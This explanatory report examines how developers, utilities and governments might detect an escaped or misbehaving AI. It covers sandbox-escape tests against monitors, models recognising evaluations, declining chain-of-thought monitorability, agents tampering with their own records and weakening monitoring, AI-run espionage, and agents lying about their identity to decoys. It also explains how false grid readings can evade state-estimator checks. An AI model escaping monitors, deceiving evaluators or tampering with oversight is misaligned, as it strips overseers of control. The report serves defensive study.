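In a third experiment, closer to the problem of an AI leaving its limits, models tried to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The newest model in the study, identified by the institute only by the code name DERWENT, did so in 32 per cent.

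Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64 per cent of its runs. If refusals count as failures to escape, it got out unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs, which is the better guide to what happens when a person tells the model to escape. The 45 per cent figure, which excludes refusals, is more relevant to a treacherous turn, because an AI with its own reason to leave would not refuse. Both figures come from a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, so a better sandbox, by forcing more complicated escapes, also makes the monitor more useful.

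In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told they were being monitored. None of this proves bad intent, since a model might write less for many reasons, but it makes good behaviour under observation weaker evidence of how a model behaves in general.

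OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines why models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. It tracks two proxies for monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing, and how well it can control what it writes. Better text prediction in the base model and some design changes improve unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, can increase control over the writing, as can training on text that other models produced. The paper calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. This is worse than a fault in one model, because the causes are largely the methods developers use to improve models.

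OpenAI had been more optimistic in March, when it reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that leading models had little such control, and treated this as a safeguard. By September, safety researchers were saying that Astra reasoned less in visible text. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report this kind of change.

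An AI's written reasoning can still reveal misbehaviour. OpenAI reported that Astra's agents had tried to tamper with their own records and weaken the monitoring of jobs on its internal computers, and that their reasoning remained transparent as they did. METR found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself. The UK institute still considers monitoring this reasoning useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

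*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) raises the possibility that models are getting safer and also harder to monitor. That may well be true, but a developer would then rely more on its training having worked and be less able to check whether it had.

### How far tools that read a model's internal activity can be trusted

If a model stops writing down its thoughts, researchers can look instead at its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that translates activations into English and then back into numbers, so researchers can measure how closely the result matches the original. A close match does not guarantee that every statement in the English is true.

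*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the method picked up signs that Claude took the exercise for a test on 26 per cent of problems in a well-known coding set. In conversations with real users, the figure was under 1 per cent. An AI would have to tell tests from real use to carry out a treacherous turn. These results suggest that Claude already does so to some extent without saying so, and they show that a tool of this kind can detect it.

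Researchers have lowered their ambitions for this work. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the pursuit of a near-complete understanding of models contributed nothing to one of the field's most useful results. That result came from subtracting a model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another.

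Anthropic's team has reached a similar position. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating its activity into text is proving tractable. Such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on working systems, though the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This judgement deserves weight because Anthropic built the tools and has good reason to think well of them.

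### METR's review of Anthropic's case for low risk

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is the most detailed argument by a developer that it would notice a dangerous model. The report concerns *misalignment*, in which a model pursues ends its developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its estimate of the danger in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

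The important case for early warning is severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic does not know about. The company calls this very unlikely, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the models in question, and its tests of their behaviour. Each alone supports only "unlikely", so the conclusion depends on combining them. That is reasonable if they fail for different reasons. But if a model hides its aim well, two of them could fail together, because the record of earlier models and the tests of the current one both rest largely on observed behaviour. If such a model did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

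In October, METR published an outside opinion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

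The review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing, which makes the criticism more credible. METR had much better access for a separate review of AI's role in speeding up research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

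If METR is right, Anthropic's models were safe in July chiefly because they were not yet capable enough to be dangerous. That protection disappears as models improve, even if nobody makes a mistake.

### Which AIs would a developer notice?

A developer would probably notice an AI that runs on the developer's own computers and has to do something long or complicated to achieve its aim. Long plans still tend to leave written reasoning, and complicated escapes nearly always set off the monitor in the UK tests. Most of the clumsy attempts that the gradual view predicts would fall into this group. Someone would still have to understand the alert and stop the agent.

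An AI that needs only one or two simple steps has a much better chance of going unnoticed, particularly if the steps look like part of its job. The developer would see an ordinary action with little reasoning attached. The patient AI that Bostrom described would be even harder to detect, because it would do nothing wrong until late. Its activations might be the only evidence, and the tools for reading them are not yet good enough to rely on alone. A developer would be more likely to miss this AI than catch it, though nobody has shown that any current model is like this.

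None of these methods works on a copy running where no developer can monitor it, such as a published model, a stolen one or an escaped AI on rented machines. The developer would have no reasoning, actions, activations or workload to examine. A developer that still had the original model could study it and tell others what behaviour to look for, but the first alarm would have to come from the owners of the computers that the copy was using or attacking.

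## What can the operator of a power grid or water system see?

If an escaped AI is running where no developer can watch it, a utility may be the first organisation able to notice it. Utilities watch their machinery closely to keep it running. Many pay much less attention to the network that carries commands to the machinery, though an intruder would show up there first.

### Watching the network and checking the physics

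Security staff can detect an intruder in operational technology in two ways. One is to watch network traffic and log-ins. A monitoring device receives a copy of the messages that pass between the control room and the controllers, and identifies what each message does, such as reading a pressure or closing a valve. Software then compares the traffic with a record of normal traffic. This works better on control networks than on office networks because control traffic is more repetitive. A controller may exchange the same few messages with the same two computers for years, so a message from a third computer stands out. Log-in records show who connected, when and from where.

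Ordinary office security software is a poor substitute for industrial network monitoring because it cannot interpret industrial protocols, according to Dragos' *xOT-Native Network Visibility and Security Monitoring* (2026). Dragos, an American company, sells such monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in this claim.

The other way is to check the equipment's readings against the laws of physics. Suppose the meters on a water tank report 100 cubic metres an hour flowing in and 80 flowing out. If the tank has a floor area of 200 square metres, the level should rise by 10 centimetres an hour. If the gauge shows no rise, either a reading is wrong or water is escaping. This check requires no knowledge of hacking, so it could catch an AI that used a method no one had seen before.

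But the tank check cannot distinguish a leak from a stuck gauge or a falsified reading. Like other physics checks, it also usually cannot detect an intruder until they have changed a setting or a reading. Network monitoring can reveal an intruder earlier, while they are still exploring.

### How many operators have monitoring

Dragos' *OT Threat Landscape 2026* estimates that fewer than 10 per cent of operational technology networks worldwide have meaningful monitoring. Dragos' *Launched*, which summarises the company's annual report, says that 46 per cent of the organisations Dragos had assessed had adequate monitoring. The two figures can both be right, since organisations that pay for a security assessment probably care more about security than most. Both figures come from a company that earns more if readers find them alarming.

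Surveys by other organisations also show large gaps. In 2026 the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, polled almost 700 practitioners, and only 13 per cent claimed they could see every step of an attack across their office and industrial systems (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*). The figure was 12.6 per cent a year earlier, when the SANS Institute found the largest gaps near the controllers and process equipment, which is the worst place for them because commands take physical effect there.

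Many operators do not know what equipment they have. In a Palo Alto Networks survey, 68 per cent of security and operations leaders could not see every device on their industrial networks, and 74 per cent had not combined their office and industrial security work (Pogorelec, 2026, *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment*). A Honeywell survey suggests that managers underestimate the problem, since 88 per cent of respondents called their security programme mature but only 21 per cent had a complete list of their equipment (gHale, 2026, *Visibility Key to Reducing Security Risk*). Both companies sell security products, but respondents had little obvious reason to exaggerate their own ignorance.

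Detection may also be getting slower. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that SANS respondents caught 41 per cent of incidents within 24 hours. The SANS Institute reported 49 per cent in 2025. Better monitoring could also explain the drop, because it can uncover old intrusions and so make detection look slower. Neither figure includes intrusions that nobody has found.

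Monitoring seems to help. Zorz reports that dedicated industrial detection systems caught 38 per cent of the year's incidents, more than any other method. Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 days across the industry. Some of that difference probably comes from money and staff, since organisations that can afford full monitoring can also afford other defences. Ransomware is also an easy test of detection, because the criminals eventually announce themselves to demand payment.

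Without monitoring, the first sign of an intruder is often a machine behaving oddly. In 30 per cent of the incidents Dragos worked on in 2025, the investigation began when somebody noticed something seemed wrong in operations. In many of those cases, nobody had collected the data that would have shown whether an intruder was involved. Dragos also found that 82 per cent of organisations had no clear criteria for when an operating problem should lead to a cyber investigation. An engineer at such a utility who sees a pump stop for no obvious reason will call a mechanic, which is usually the right decision.

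### An intruder who looks like staff

An intruder who logs in with a real employee's password is hard to detect, even on a well-monitored network. The firewall allows the connection, and the log shows the employee's name. If the intruder then uses only the tools that come with the computer, which security staff call *living off the land*, antivirus software finds nothing foreign to block. In 56 per cent of Dragos' tests, specialists hired by clients to attack their networks lived off the land without setting off an alert. In 73 per cent of all the incidents Dragos has handled, intruders used stolen credentials for a remote-access system or for a *jump host*, the computer that staff pass through to reach the control network.

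The best-known group to operate this way is Volt Typhoon, which the US government says works for the Chinese state. Dragos (2026) tracks it as VOLTZITE. US agencies reported in February 2024 that the group had kept access to some victims' systems for at least five years, and judged that it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis.

The dwell time is well documented at one small utility, Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments in Massachusetts. The utility learned of the intrusion only when the FBI phoned in November 2023 to say that its network appeared to be compromised. Investigators later found that the group had been inside for more than 300 days and had collected information about how the utility ran its equipment and how its grid was laid out. In the warning-time inequality, that is a detection time of about ten months, so saving a few hours on verification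 or decision would make no difference.

Volt Typhoon has also become more interested in how to stop equipment. Dragos says the group has used engineers' workstations to copy configuration files and alarm data, and to investigate what makes a process shut down. An intruder who knows which changes set off an alarm can avoid making them.

Defenders can still look for behaviour that is unusual for the account. If a maintenance contractor logs in at 3 a.m. from abroad, or opens files on 40 computers in an hour, that is reason to phone the contractor. Those clues depend on the intruder being careless or in a hurry. An AI agent could keep to the contractor's usual hours and pace without getting bored. Slowing down would at least give defenders more time, even if they detected nothing.

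### A quiet screen is weak evidence

Control room operators depend on alarms to identify which of thousands of readings need attention. If the alarms stop working, the screen looks the same as it does when nothing is wrong.

This happened at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, on 14 August 2003. The joint US-Canadian inquiry found that a software fault stopped the control room's alarms at 14:14, and nobody in the room knew. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it. The servers that ran the alarm software then failed. Computer staff restarted one of them without asking the control room whether its alarms were working again.

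Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected. The operators did not realise that their system was unreliable until about 15:42, almost an hour and a half after the alarms stopped. At 16:06 another major line disconnected and the failure spread beyond control. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The inquiry thought that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:06 might have prevented the wider blackout. The operators had 24 minutes to do that after they realised the problem, and would have had nearly two hours if they had known about the alarm failure as soon as it happened.

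Nobody attacked FirstEnergy, but an intruder who switched off the alarms could put operators in the same position. As a cheap partial defence, the alarm system can send a test signal every minute to a separate device that sounds an alarm if the signal stops.

This would not help against an intruder who leaves the alarms running and feeds them false readings. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, did so while damaging centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the German control-system specialist Ralph Langner found that an early version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and showed them in a loop to operators in the control room while it interfered with the valves. Because the replayed readings came from real operation, they were consistent with one another and would have passed a simple physics check.

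Exact repetition can reveal a loop of recorded readings, because real measurements contain random noise that never repeats exactly. Engineers have also proposed making tiny random changes to the commands sent to a machine and checking that the readings respond, which an old recording would not do. Neither method is enough against an intruder who can calculate a believable response as it happens, so the operator also needs a sensor that the intruder cannot reach.

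### How a grid checks its own readings

Power grids have had a mathematical check on their readings for decades. A program called a *state estimator* combines readings from across the grid into one estimate of its condition and tests how well the readings fit together. In its simplest form, it assumes that

$$z = Hx + e$$

Here $z$ is the list of meter readings and $x$ is the list of unknown quantities that describe the state of the grid. $H$ is a table of numbers, worked out from a map of the grid, that converts any state into the readings it ought to produce. The last term, $e$, stands for small measurement errors. There are more readings than unknowns, so the program looks for the state that fits them best. If all the meters are equally accurate, this is the least-squares estimate

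$$\hat{x} = (H^{T}H)^{-1}H^{T}z$$

The *residual* is the part of the readings that this estimate fails to explain:

$$r = z - H\hat{x}$$

A small residual means the meter readings are consistent. If the residual exceeds a threshold, at least one meter is probably faulty, or the map is wrong.

In 2009, the computer scientists Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that an intruder can get past this check. Suppose the intruder picks a false change in the state, $c$, and adds exactly the readings that such a change would produce, $Hc$. The estimate then moves by $c$, and the residual becomes

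$$r' = (z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x} = r$$

The check measures only whether the readings agree with one another, and the false readings are consistent with the rest. Their errors cancel out in the residual, which stays exactly as it was before the intrusion, so no choice of threshold would detect them.

A single power line with a meter at each end shows the effect. Both meters measure the flow along the line, and the example ignores the small amount of power lost as heat. The flow is the only unknown, so $H$ is a column of two ones and the best estimate is the average of the readings. Suppose the true flow is 100 megawatts and the alarm sounds if any residual is larger than 5 megawatts.

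| | Meter A | Meter B | Estimate | Residuals | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 101 | 99 | 100 | +1, −1 | No |
| Meter A falsified | 61 | 99 | 80 | −19, +19 | Yes |
| Both lowered by 40 | 61 | 59 | 60 | +1, −1 | No |

In the last row, the operator believes the line is carrying 60 megawatts when it is carrying 100. She might send more power down it and overload it.

If a third meter that the intruder cannot alter is added and reads 100, the estimate becomes 73.3, the residuals are −12.3, −14.3 and +26.7, and the alarm sounds. But the protected meter has the largest residual. A common way to deal with bad data is to discard the reading with the largest residual and recalculate, which here would remove the only true reading and silence the alarm. A utility that pays for protected meters therefore also has to set its software to give their readings more weight than the others.

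A real grid needs enough protected meters to determine its whole state without readings from the others, as Rakesh Bobba and colleagues showed in 2010. The intruder cannot change the protected readings, so $H_P c$ must equal zero, where $H_P$ contains the rows of $H$ for the protected meters. When those meters are enough to determine the state, the only solution is $c = 0$, so the intruder cannot change anything without raising the residual. This requires at least as many protected meters as there are unknowns, which can mean thousands on a large grid. Most utilities would have to start with the lines and substations where a wrong estimate would do the most harm.

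An intruder also needs to alter many meters at once and to know $H$, or at least the relevant part of it. The network diagrams and configuration files that groups such as Volt Typhoon copy are useful partly because they help an intruder work out $H$. Real grids follow more complicated equations than this simple version, which makes convincing false readings harder to calculate, but not impossible. AI is already very good at this sort of calculation, so restricting access to the meters and keeping the grid's layout secret protect the grid better than the difficulty of the mathematics does.

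The check can also fail through ordinary human error. On the day of the 2003 blackout, the state estimator at the Midwest's regional grid coordinator began producing large mismatches at about 12:15 because the software still listed an out-of-service line as working. An analyst turned off the automatic runs, fixed the problem, then went to lunch without turning them back on. A second line outage that the software had not registered caused more trouble, and the estimator was not fully working again until 16:04, two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

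### What Polish operators lost sight of

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers hit at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a heat and power plant serving almost half a million customers, and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident response teams, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

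At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the devices that let the regional grid company monitor and control each site remotely. The company lost contact with the farms, which kept generating electricity. Dragos calls this loss of view and loss of control. To find out what a farm was producing, control room staff would have had to infer it from meters elsewhere or send someone to look. According to CERT Polska, the attackers also had enough access to disrupt generation, although losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the national grid.

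The farms also show how hard it is to keep measurements independent. Many devices still had their factory passwords, and CERT Polska says operators in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords at several sites. Two meters that share a password aren't independent, however far apart they are, because an attacker who learns it can get into both.

The large heat and power plant escaped because security software on its computers recognised the destructive program and blocked it. There had been signs for months. Between March and July, an intruder explored the plant's network, mostly during business hours, and took a particular interest in computers with "scada" in their names. In a later round, the intruder relied partly on tools built into Windows, which staff use every day. The security software detected a probable attempt to steal passwords in the first round, but in the second half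 of July the intruder still copied the plant's entire database of accounts. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same people carried out both rounds.

A second, smaller heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 people, did lose equipment. This became public only in August 2026, in CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The attackers got in through a private mobile data network that the grid company used to communicate with its sites. They entered this network from a wind farm and found a controller at the plant that accepted a factory password.

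| Date and time | What happened at the smaller plant |
|---|---|
| 18 December | The attackers begin scanning the mobile network and reach the plant |
| 21 December | They scan the plant's internal network |
| 25 December | They connect to three industrial controllers |
| 29 December, about 05:30 | They return to the plant's network |
| About 07:00 | A steam turbine and the water treatment system stop |
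| About 07:30 | Staff start recovery, with the attackers still inside |
| About 10:10 | The attackers' last activity on the plant's network |

The plant's operator first attributed the shutdown to a mistake by a contractor's engineers, who were doing maintenance there at the time, and reported it for information only. CERT Polska investigated it as a possible attack because it already had reports of attacks at the other sites, which no single plant would have had.

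The plant's operators quickly restored its equipment by resetting the controllers and reloading saved copies of their programs, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The restoration also erased the controllers' own records, and the attackers had wrecked the device they came in through, so investigators needed more than three months to work out what had happened. In an emergency, a utility will nearly always restore service before it thinks about evidence, so records are safer if a separate computer collects them as they are made.

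Good network monitoring could have given the plant about eight days of warning. It is very unusual for a controller to start scanning its neighbours on a Sunday. Investigators later found the scan in the plant's traffic records, but no person or program had read them in time. An AI might give much less warning than these attackers did, judging by the speed of the models in the Booz Allen laboratory.

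### An AI that is supposed to be there

The discussion above assumes that the AI is an intruder, but a utility may also install an AI and give it a password. Companies already use AI for tasks including control-room dashboards, real-time load management and decision support by several agents, according to OpenMined, a non-profit organisation. Lee says that early adopters are moving AI into the control loop itself and that some are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms.

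If such an AI misused its access, neither kind of detection would help, because the log-in, commands and readings would all be genuine. The harm could come from a combination of individually allowed commands.

Suppose a company lets an AI run 40 battery sites, and each site may change its output by up to 25 megawatts a minute. A monitor checks every command against that limit. During high evening demand, the AI tells all 40 sites to stop supplying power in the same minute. Every command passes, but the grid loses up to 1,000 megawatts. A limit on the total change across all the sites would have prevented this. But engineers have to think of that limit beforehand, and an AI that is better than they are at finding unusual ways to run a grid may also find harmful combinations they did not think of.

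The company could instead compare the AI's commands with those a conventional controller would have given, and have a person examine large differences. This would catch gross misuse. But the company bought the AI because it makes different choices from a conventional controller, so the better the AI is at its job, the more harmless differences that person will have to examine.

The main official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. It advises operators to be careful with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before staff notice them. It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment.

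Several of its recommendations would make misuse easier to see. Operators should record each AI system's inputs and outputs, and log its actions under an identity not shared with any person or ordinary machine. If an AI and staff share an account, nobody can tell from the log which of them opened a valve. Operators should also define safe limits for the equipment and return to conventional automation when the AI's output falls outside them. It says staff can check an AI's output using separate vibration or temperature sensors, or their own senses.

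CISA's strongest recommendation is to prefer systems that push data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI a standing connection back in. An AI set up this way can study the grid and give advice, but it cannot open a circuit breaker. It could still mislead the person who reads its advice. A utility that wants an AI to balance batteries second by second also cannot use this setup.

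For AI that does control equipment, the guidance calls for a human in the loop. This works if the human has the time and knowledge to disagree. An operator who has approved 500 sensible suggestions in a row will probably approve the next one without much thought. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they would need if the system failed. Utilities with too few experienced people have the most to gain from AI but are also the least able to supervise it.

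The guidance is a year old and voluntary, and the technology has since changed. CISA and its partners described language models as tools typically used in business offices, with simpler predictive models closer to the machinery. In a December 2026 paper, Pendleton and colleagues argue that AI is entering infrastructure faster than operators can learn to manage the risks. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems that they still have. They also point out that AI depends on infrastructure. A utility that relies on a remote AI to manage its grid may therefore lose access to the AI during a blackout, when it needs the AI to help restore power.

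They argue for acting now mainly because these systems will be much harder to change once utilities have built their operations around them. This seems right, particularly for monitoring. A separate log, a one-way data link or a limit on combined commands is a modest addition while engineers are still designing a system, but adding one later may mean taking a working part of the grid out of service.

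## How could officials tell an AI acting alone from a state, a criminal or a fault?

When a circuit breaker opens unexpectedly, the operator usually can't tell why. A foreign government, a gang after a ransom, an AI that nobody controls and a worn-out relay could all produce the same reading. *Attribution* means establishing who or what caused an attack. Governments want it because they would respond to each cause differently.

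### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND used an exercise called Robot Insurgency to explore how officials might handle such a case, running it four times over two months beginning in spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Participants played the US president's senior national security advisers and had two hours to recommend a response to a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future.

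In the first of the game's two turns, a massive cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, an expert tells the players that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control, which have spread through systems worldwide and are taking over factories. Their motives are unknown and they do not communicate.

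| Run | Current or former US principals (the most senior officials) | Current or former US government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Only 17 of the 50 players had worked in government, although they filled every seat in the fourth run.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to act forcefully to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the AI spread further. The players thought these responses were mutually exclusive, since the United States could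 hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. They also wanted a back channel to Beijing set up in advance.

Players in every run therefore asked for faster attribution of AI attacks. They also looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whatever the cause: strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. But they doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown and did not know which systems to disconnect first.

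When the players could not tell whether more attacks were coming, they leaned towards more aggressive responses, even disruptive ones.

RAND ran the exercise only four times and adjusted the scenario between runs. Its researchers also wrote the attack and chose to emphasise loss of control. The biggest limitation is that the organisers revealed the culprit after one game week. The exercise is therefore good evidence of what people would do once told who was responsible, but not of whether anyone could work that out or how long it would take. The players also knew from the beginning that they were dealing with a cyberattack, so they never had to rule out a fault. They probably had a fair idea of where the scenario was going too, because the exercise belonged to a series called Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at every intellectual task).

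### Whether an AI did it, and whether anyone told it to

Working out who was responsible for an attack means establishing both whether an AI or a person carried it out and whether a person was directing it. An investigator could correctly find that an AI had broken in but wrongly conclude that nobody had sent it.

A 2025 espionage campaign would have been easy to mistake for an AI acting alone. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes works for the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved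 the important steps, such as moving from exploring a network to breaking in, using stolen passwords, and deciding what data to take. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

The victims' networks would have recorded almost only Claude's work. The attackers gave their approvals to Claude directly, so a victim could have seen at most a pause in its activity.

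Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they had split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. This allowed them to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts, and notified victims and the authorities. Anthropic does not set out its evidence that the Chinese state was responsible.

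Anthropic could see both what people typed to Claude and what Claude then did. But Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report on detecting AI-run attacks, expect attackers to divide their work among several companies' models, as hackers did when they used Claude and an OpenAI model against the Mexican government. Each company would then see only part of the attack, and no company would see what an open model did on the attackers' own machines.

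Some cases don't fit clearly into one category. People at OpenAI had told their agents to hack something in July 2026, but nobody had told them to hack Hugging Face. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists about detecting an AI outside human control. Several doubted that human-directed and autonomous attacks can be clearly separated, and one expected many incidents in which a person sets a broad task and the agent pursues it by methods nobody authorised.

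Distinguishing highly autonomous agents under human control from those outside it is an unsolved problem, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues. One clue they offer is that an agent that stops at decision points may be waiting for a person's approval. But an agent might also stop because its server is busy, and an agent whose operator approved everything in advance would not need to pause for approval.

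### Signs of an AI on a network

Officials can more easily tell whether an AI is carrying out an attack than whether anyone is directing it. The signs below come mainly from Anthropic's account and the interviews by Bollinger and colleagues, and each has at least one other plausible explanation.

| Sign | Why an AI might show it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Several actions a second | It does not have to type | Ordinary scanning software |
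| Many different intrusions at once | Each copy adapts to its own target | A large team of state hackers |
| Passwords or findings that turn out to be invented | Models sometimes make things up | A person working from a bad list |
| Far more skill or effort than the target deserves | It does not get tired or bored | A state group practising, or hiding its real aim |
| No sign that anyone bought passwords or tools from criminals | It can do the whole job itself | A well-funded group that makes its own |
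| The intruder repairs the flaw it came in through | It wants to keep others out | Criminals, who have long done the same to rivals |

Speed is the most obvious sign. The campaign that Anthropic disclosed peaked at several operations a second. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports that in 400 test attacks, four models typically tried their first exploit after about 30 seconds. Such speed rules out a person at a keyboard, but not a simple program. All three experts whom Bollinger and colleagues asked about behaviour were sceptical of timing as a main sign, and one expected a rogue AI to work office hours.

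Parallel activity is more informative when the intrusions differ. A conventional worm does the same thing on every computer it infects, so defenders who recognise it once can block it everywhere. In the 400 test attacks, GPT-4o-mini, a small and rather old model, used 98 different strategies in 100 attempts at the same target. Software that looks for a known sequence of commands would miss most of these attacks. The paper suggests watching instead for the move from one phase of an attack to the next, such as from exploring a network to exploiting it.

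Errors revealed AI attackers more often in 2025 than they do now. Claude told its operators that it had obtained passwords, which turned out not to work, and presented public information as a discovery. But Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that the many invented bug reports software maintainers received in 2025 had apparently stopped by 2026. Such errors will probably become even rarer as models improve.

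The three experts had most confidence in disproportion as a sign of an AI acting alone. One said that a person might disguise a single function in a program, whereas an AI might disguise the entire program with a thoroughness normally seen only from a state. Bollinger and colleagues published this in June 2026, when they knew of no confirmed rogue attack by an AI. Two attacks the following month fitted the sign rather well. One was on Hugging Face, largely over how a test was graded, and the other was on an unrelated software project in the UK test. Two incidents, both from hacking tests, are weak evidence, but the other signs have less.

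### Decoys built to attract agents

A *honeypot* is a decoy, such as a fake server or password, that has no legitimate use, so any use of it is suspicious. Defenders have used honeypots against people for decades, and some researchers now build them to detect whether a visitor is an AI.

Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, put fake servers on the internet and hid instructions in the text that a visitor would see after connecting. An ordinary hacking program ignores the instructions because it can't understand language. A person could follow them but would take a while to read them, so a visitor that obeys within a second or two is probably an AI. By early 2026, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the servers had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts, of which 14 seemed to come from AI agents. Only three of those were confirmed by both tests, obeying the instructions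 and responding quickly. The decoys were low-value targets and could detect only fully autonomous agents, so these numbers are weak evidence of how many agents were attacking power companies. They also predate the summer's incidents.

In a newer project, *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the model. They built decoys that require a visitor to reveal something about itself before it gets access. One imitates a server that holds keys and passwords for electrical substations. The visitor has to state which AI model it is running and write short documents, such as an operator's log entry. Models have recognisable writing habits, so the documents are evidence of which model wrote them even when the stated name is false.

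The researchers tested attacks by 15 models. Many agents gave false names, and one Grok agent tried 69 different strings in a single run, but most gave their real name at some point. Combining the stated name with the writing style identified the right model in 90 to 92 per cent of runs. Writing style alone identified it in 36 to 54 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing.

Another of their decoys identifies the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. For example, it leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records when the caller stops waiting, because different harnesses wait for different lengths of time. It picked the right harness out of four in 92 per cent of runs.

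Attackers can order their agents to give a false model name. When the researchers did so with six models, the agents gave the false name in 92 per cent of runs. The combined method's accuracy fell from 95 to 8 per cent because it accepts any plausible name. Writing style still identified the model in 77 per cent of these runs, although the researchers had already collected samples from all six. A defender who expects deception would do better to rely on writing style than on the name an agent gives.

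Even correctly identifying the AI model does not show who was in charge, because a state, a thief and an unsupervised agent could all be using the same one.

Decoys also have to be in the right place. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes small laboratory tests in which an AI agent tried to steal records. When the system leaked a real password, the agent used it and ignored the decoys nearby. Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked password with a fake one, and an agent running on another small model used it in 19 of 20 sessions. Fixing the leak without adding a decoy stopped the thefts just as well, so the fake password was useful only for detecting the intruder.

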